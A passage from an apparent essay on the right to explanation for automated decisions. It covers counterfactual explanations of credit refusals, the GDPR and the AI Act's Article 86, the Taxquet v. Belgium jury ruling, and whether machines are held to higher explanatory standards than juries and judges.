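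Eva can use this without seeing the formula. If the company has missed a second job that pays her 400 euros a month, she can send in her payslips and ask for a new decision. If the figure is right, she knows what to aim for before she applies again. She can also argue that the requirement is unreasonable, because someone who earns 1,800 euros a month can afford to spend 10 on a phone.

Now suppose that the company uses a different method. It keeps a list of districts where many past customers failed to pay. Applicants from those districts must earn at least 2,200 euros, and everyone else must earn at least 1,500. Eva lives in a listed district, so the company refuses her, and it can again tell her truthfully that it would have accepted her if she had earned 2,200 euros. The explanation is the same word for word. Other changes to her application would have had different effects, however:

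| Change to Eva's application | Points formula | District rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | Refused (32 points) | Refused |
| Income of 2,200 euros | Accepted (40 points) | Accepted |
| No unpaid bill | Accepted (42 points) | Refused |
| Address in an unlisted district, all else the same | Refused (32 points) | Accepted |

If Eva pays her bill and applies again, she succeeds under the points formula but fails under the district rule. She also has a much stronger complaint under the district rule, especially if most people in the listed districts belong to an ethnic minority. She can't learn from the sentence about her income which rule the company used. Even under the points formula, a higher income, a paid bill or three more years at the same address would each have been enough, so the company can choose which change to mention.

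A company that wanted to hide the district rule could therefore do so with a true statement. Whether this works depends largely on how strictly courts apply the rest of the ruling. A company has to say which personal data it used, which under the district rule includes Eva's address. If it also has to say how changing each of these facts would have affected the decision, the two methods can be told apart. A data protection authority with access to the system could test all the changes itself. It would then know how the program had treated Eva, though it might still not know how the program works, because an opaque network could give the same answers as either method for every application the authority tried.

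### When a person decides with the help of a program

The GDPR right covers fully automated decisions. In 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice interpreted this broadly, ruling that a score counts as an automated decision if the company that receives it relies heavily on it. But if a clerk considers the score along with other things and then refuses the customer, the right may not apply.

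The EU's AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence, covers some of these cases. Under the current text, given in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, a person can ask for an explanation if an organisation bases a decision on output from a "high-risk" AI system and the decision significantly affects her in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must explain what part the system played and what the main elements of the decision were, even if another company built the system. A clerk who combined a score with her own judgement would presumably have to account for both. According to Leaseurope, the trade body for leasing companies, the high-risk category includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness.

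The article applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. BEUC, the European consumers' organisation, takes this to mean in *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that someone entitled to an explanation under the GDPR gets it under that law alone. BEUC also wants officials to interpret the new right in line with the *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling, so that an explanation must be good enough to let a person recognise a violation and complain about it. It would like companies to explain such decisions without being asked.

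It is doubtful whether anyone can use the new right yet. The AI Act has applied in general since 2 August 2026, with exceptions listed in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. These include the rules that classify systems as high-risk, but not Article 86. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains that the EU postponed the classification rules in July 2026, and that they now apply to credit scoring and similar uses from 2 December 2027. Until then, an applicant who invokes Article 86 depends on a category that has no legal force. The GDPR right is available now, but it may change as well. Kowalski (2026), in *AI Act*, reports that a separate proposal to amend the GDPR was still before the European Parliament in August.

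### Four times yes

In July 1991 somebody murdered a prominent Belgian politician in Liège and tried to kill his partner. Richard Taxquet and seven others went on trial for these crimes in October 2003. The European Court of Human Rights' *Taxquet v. Belgium* (2010) describes an instruction that the foreman of a Belgian jury had to read to the other jurors before they deliberated. It said that jurors did not have to explain how they had become convinced and only had to answer the question "Are you inwardly convinced?"

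The presiding judge asked the jury 32 questions. Four were about Taxquet: whether he had killed the politician, whether he had tried to kill the partner, and whether each act was premeditated. The jury answered yes to all four. But the question about the killing covered carrying it out, giving help without which it could not have happened, and inciting someone else to do it through gifts, threats, abuse of power, a speech or a printed picture. Taxquet could not tell which of these the jurors believed he had done.

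Taxquet also could not tell which evidence had convinced the jury. An anonymous informer had told the police that he was one of six people who planned the murder, and the trial court refused to have the informer questioned. In early 2006 one of the other defendants said on television that he had been the informer, that he had passed on another defendant's accusations, and that the Belgian state had paid him about 74,000 euros. The jury may have ignored the whole story or treated it as decisive, and nobody could find out which because the jury gave no reasons.

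In 2009 seven judges of the European Court of Human Rights ruled that the trial had been unfair and that a verdict should indicate precisely why the jury had answered each question as it did. The case then went to the court's Grand Chamber of 17 judges. The governments of Britain, Ireland and France, where juries did not give reasons, intervened. The Irish government argued that reasons were incompatible with the secrecy of the jury room, which allows jurors to speak frankly, and wondered how a system that had worked for centuries could suddenly breach human rights.

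The Grand Chamber also ruled for Taxquet, but on narrower grounds. It held that jurors do not have to give reasons. A trial is fair only if the accused, and indeed the public, can understand the verdict, because this protects people from arbitrary power. Other safeguards can make that possible:

- The presiding judge can give the jurors directions about the law or the evidence.
- The judge can put precise, unambiguous questions to them, so that their answers form a framework for the verdict.
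- The accused may be able to appeal.

The judges also examined the indictment, which set out the charges. It gave a long history of the investigation, including the other defendants' many contradictory statements, but did not indicate which evidence counted against Taxquet. The questions were brief and identical for all eight defendants, so he could not tell from them how the jury distinguished his role from the others' or why it thought the attack on the partner was premeditated. This mattered more because the trial had lasted over two months and was complicated in fact and law. He had no ordinary appeal, since Belgium's highest court reviewed only points of law.

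The judges contrasted this with the trial of the French official Maurice Papon, in which the jury had answered 768 questions. An earlier ruling had accepted that the questions were precise enough to make up for the lack of reasons. Taxquet received 4,000 euros in compensation, and Belgian law allowed him to ask for his trial to be reopened.

A long list of questions has an advantage over reasons written afterwards. The jurors have to answer the questions to reach the verdict, so the answers are part of the decision, much as a language model's written steps can be part of how it reaches its answer. Reasons written later may be a rationalisation, and if twelve jurors reached the same verdict for different reasons, no single account would be faithful to all of them. But even 768 answers do not show why a juror believed one witness and doubted another.

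By the time of the final ruling, Belgium had changed its law so that the professional judges and the jurors write down the main reasons together after the jury has reached its verdict. Judge Sverre Erik Jebens, who agreed that Taxquet's trial was unfair, doubted that this would help. Because the professional judges have not taken part in the deliberations, he questioned whether what they write can truly reflect the jurors' opinion or give the accused any more clarity. People have the same worry about post-hoc explanations of neural networks. In Spain the jurors themselves have to give a short statement of their reasons and the evidence behind them, so it is at least possible to ask this of ordinary citizens.

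The Grand Chamber's ruling left room for argument about what juries elsewhere must do. An article whose abstract appeared on the ECHR Blog (2011) argues that the ruling appears to confirm the traditional common-law jury but contains remarks that could threaten it. Later rulings have been lenient. In another Belgian case, which Lexploria summarises, a jury convicted a woman of premeditated murder without giving reasons. The Strasbourg judges found no violation in 2015, holding that she could understand her conviction from the questions put to the jury, the sentencing judgment and the later judgment of Belgium's highest court taken together. The Grand Chamber agreed in 2016. The court thus accepted an explanation that came partly from judges who had not decided whether she was guilty.

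### Is the machine's standard higher?

A woman who was refused a phone contract has a right to know how the decision was made, while a man sentenced to 20 years in prison may have to work out for himself why the jury convicted him. This is a strong example for people who think we hold machines to a double standard. The same court that excused jurors from giving reasons also said that a fair trial matters most where the penalties are heaviest.

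Part of the difference is justified. Taxquet had sat through the trial, and his lawyers could challenge the evidence in front of the jury. CK did not know which facts the agency had used and could not dispute them before the refusal. A fault in the agency's method, like one in a bail algorithm, also affects many people, whereas a jury decides one case and then disbands.

Professional judges are a closer comparison for the agency, since they also decide case after case. The Strasbourg court requires them to state clearly enough what their decisions are based on. They must address the essential issues but don't need to answer every argument in detail. The agency owes CK roughly the same. Müller sees the GDPR's demands as reflecting those we already make of people, who must be able to justify their actions to some extent.

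The judge and the agency differ mainly in whether a court can check that their explanations are true. An appeal court can read the trial judge's written reasons but has no other access to her thinking. A court that doubts the agency's explanation can order the agency to hand over its system, then test whether the explanation is true. In most countries the jury room is closed to outsiders, so a defendant has to rely on the safeguards around it.

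### An explanation from a system that is nearly always right

CK had good reason to be suspicious, because the information the agency gave her did not fit the refusal. If everybody knew that a credit system was right about 99 applicants in 100, it would be less obvious why a refused applicant should get an explanation.

Grant, Behrends and Basl, whose argument came up in connection with bail, would answer that she is also owed proper consideration. This duty requires the decision maker to have good grounds for thinking that the facts he uses are relevant, and to base the decision on those facts. A clerk who passes on the output of an opaque system can meet neither requirement.

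A teacher who graded essays by weighing them would nearly always give the right grade if the longer essays in the class happened to be the better ones. A student with a fair grade could still complain that nobody had read her essay. The Strasbourg judges made a similar point when they wrote that reasoned decisions show the parties that they have been heard, and so make people more willing to accept them. On this view, an explanation helps someone to correct a mistake and also lets her see that the decision was about her.

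One difficulty with this argument is that a company that has carefully tested its system, and found it right 99 times in 100, does have evidence that the system's output depends on something relevant. It has taken care over its applicants as a group, and it is debatable whether it owes each of them more. Another difficulty is that people may prefer accuracy when they have to choose. Most patients would rather have a reliable blood test than a doctor who listens patiently and is wrong one time in five. The argument is more persuasive for a prison sentence than for a phone contract, where few customers expect anyone to think about them at length.

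Others reply that it is a mistake to ask for explanations of how a system works. People want transparency so that similar cases are treated alike, and so that they can plan, challenge decisions and know whom to trust. For these purposes they need an account of why a decision is correct, if it is, and that account does not have to describe how the system reached it. In 2019, for example, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied an algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care, and found that it predicted how much each patient would cost. This finding makes clear what the program did, but it doesn't tell a patient whether she should have got the extra care, because cost is only a stand-in for need. Hospitals had spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white ones, so the algorithm underestimated how ill the Black patients were.

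One proposal along these lines is to add a second program that argues for each decision the first one makes. Suppose one system is right 99 per cent of the time but gives no reasons, and another gives reasons but is right 80 per cent of the time. If they disagree, it seems we should follow the more accurate one unless the other's reasons include a decisive fact, for example that the applicant's supposed debt belongs to someone with the same name. Once we know this, the 99 per cent figure no longer applies to her case. Reasons can therefore be worth having even if they did not produce the decision.

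A program that generates an argument for every decision may also produce persuasive arguments for the wrong ones. Defenders of the approach answer that people are better at finding mistakes in someone else's argument than at building a sound one themselves, and that a more accurate system will make fewer bad decisions that need defending. This is reasonable when the reader knows the subject, but less reassuring when a customer with no experience of credit scoring is reading about her own refusal and the program can always generate another argument.

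The proposal also works only if someone is prepared to change the decision when the reasons fail. Suppose Eva's company uses the district rule, and a second program justifies the refusal by citing her unpaid bill. She pays the bill and applies again. A clerk who takes the stated reason seriously will accept her, and it hardly matters that the rule never took her bills into account. If the decision is automatic, as it was in CK's case, the rule will refuse her again and the second program will search for another reason.

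A decision can be wrong because of how it was made, and no later justification can repair that. The court's expert mentioned CK's sex as one of the possible inputs. If the agency lowered women's scores, the refusal would have been discriminatory even if somebody later found an excellent reason to doubt that she would pay. A clerk who goes through the case with her and is free to reverse the refusal may have given her proper consideration, although neither of them knows how the program reached its score. But an authority that suspects discrimination still has to find out what the program did.
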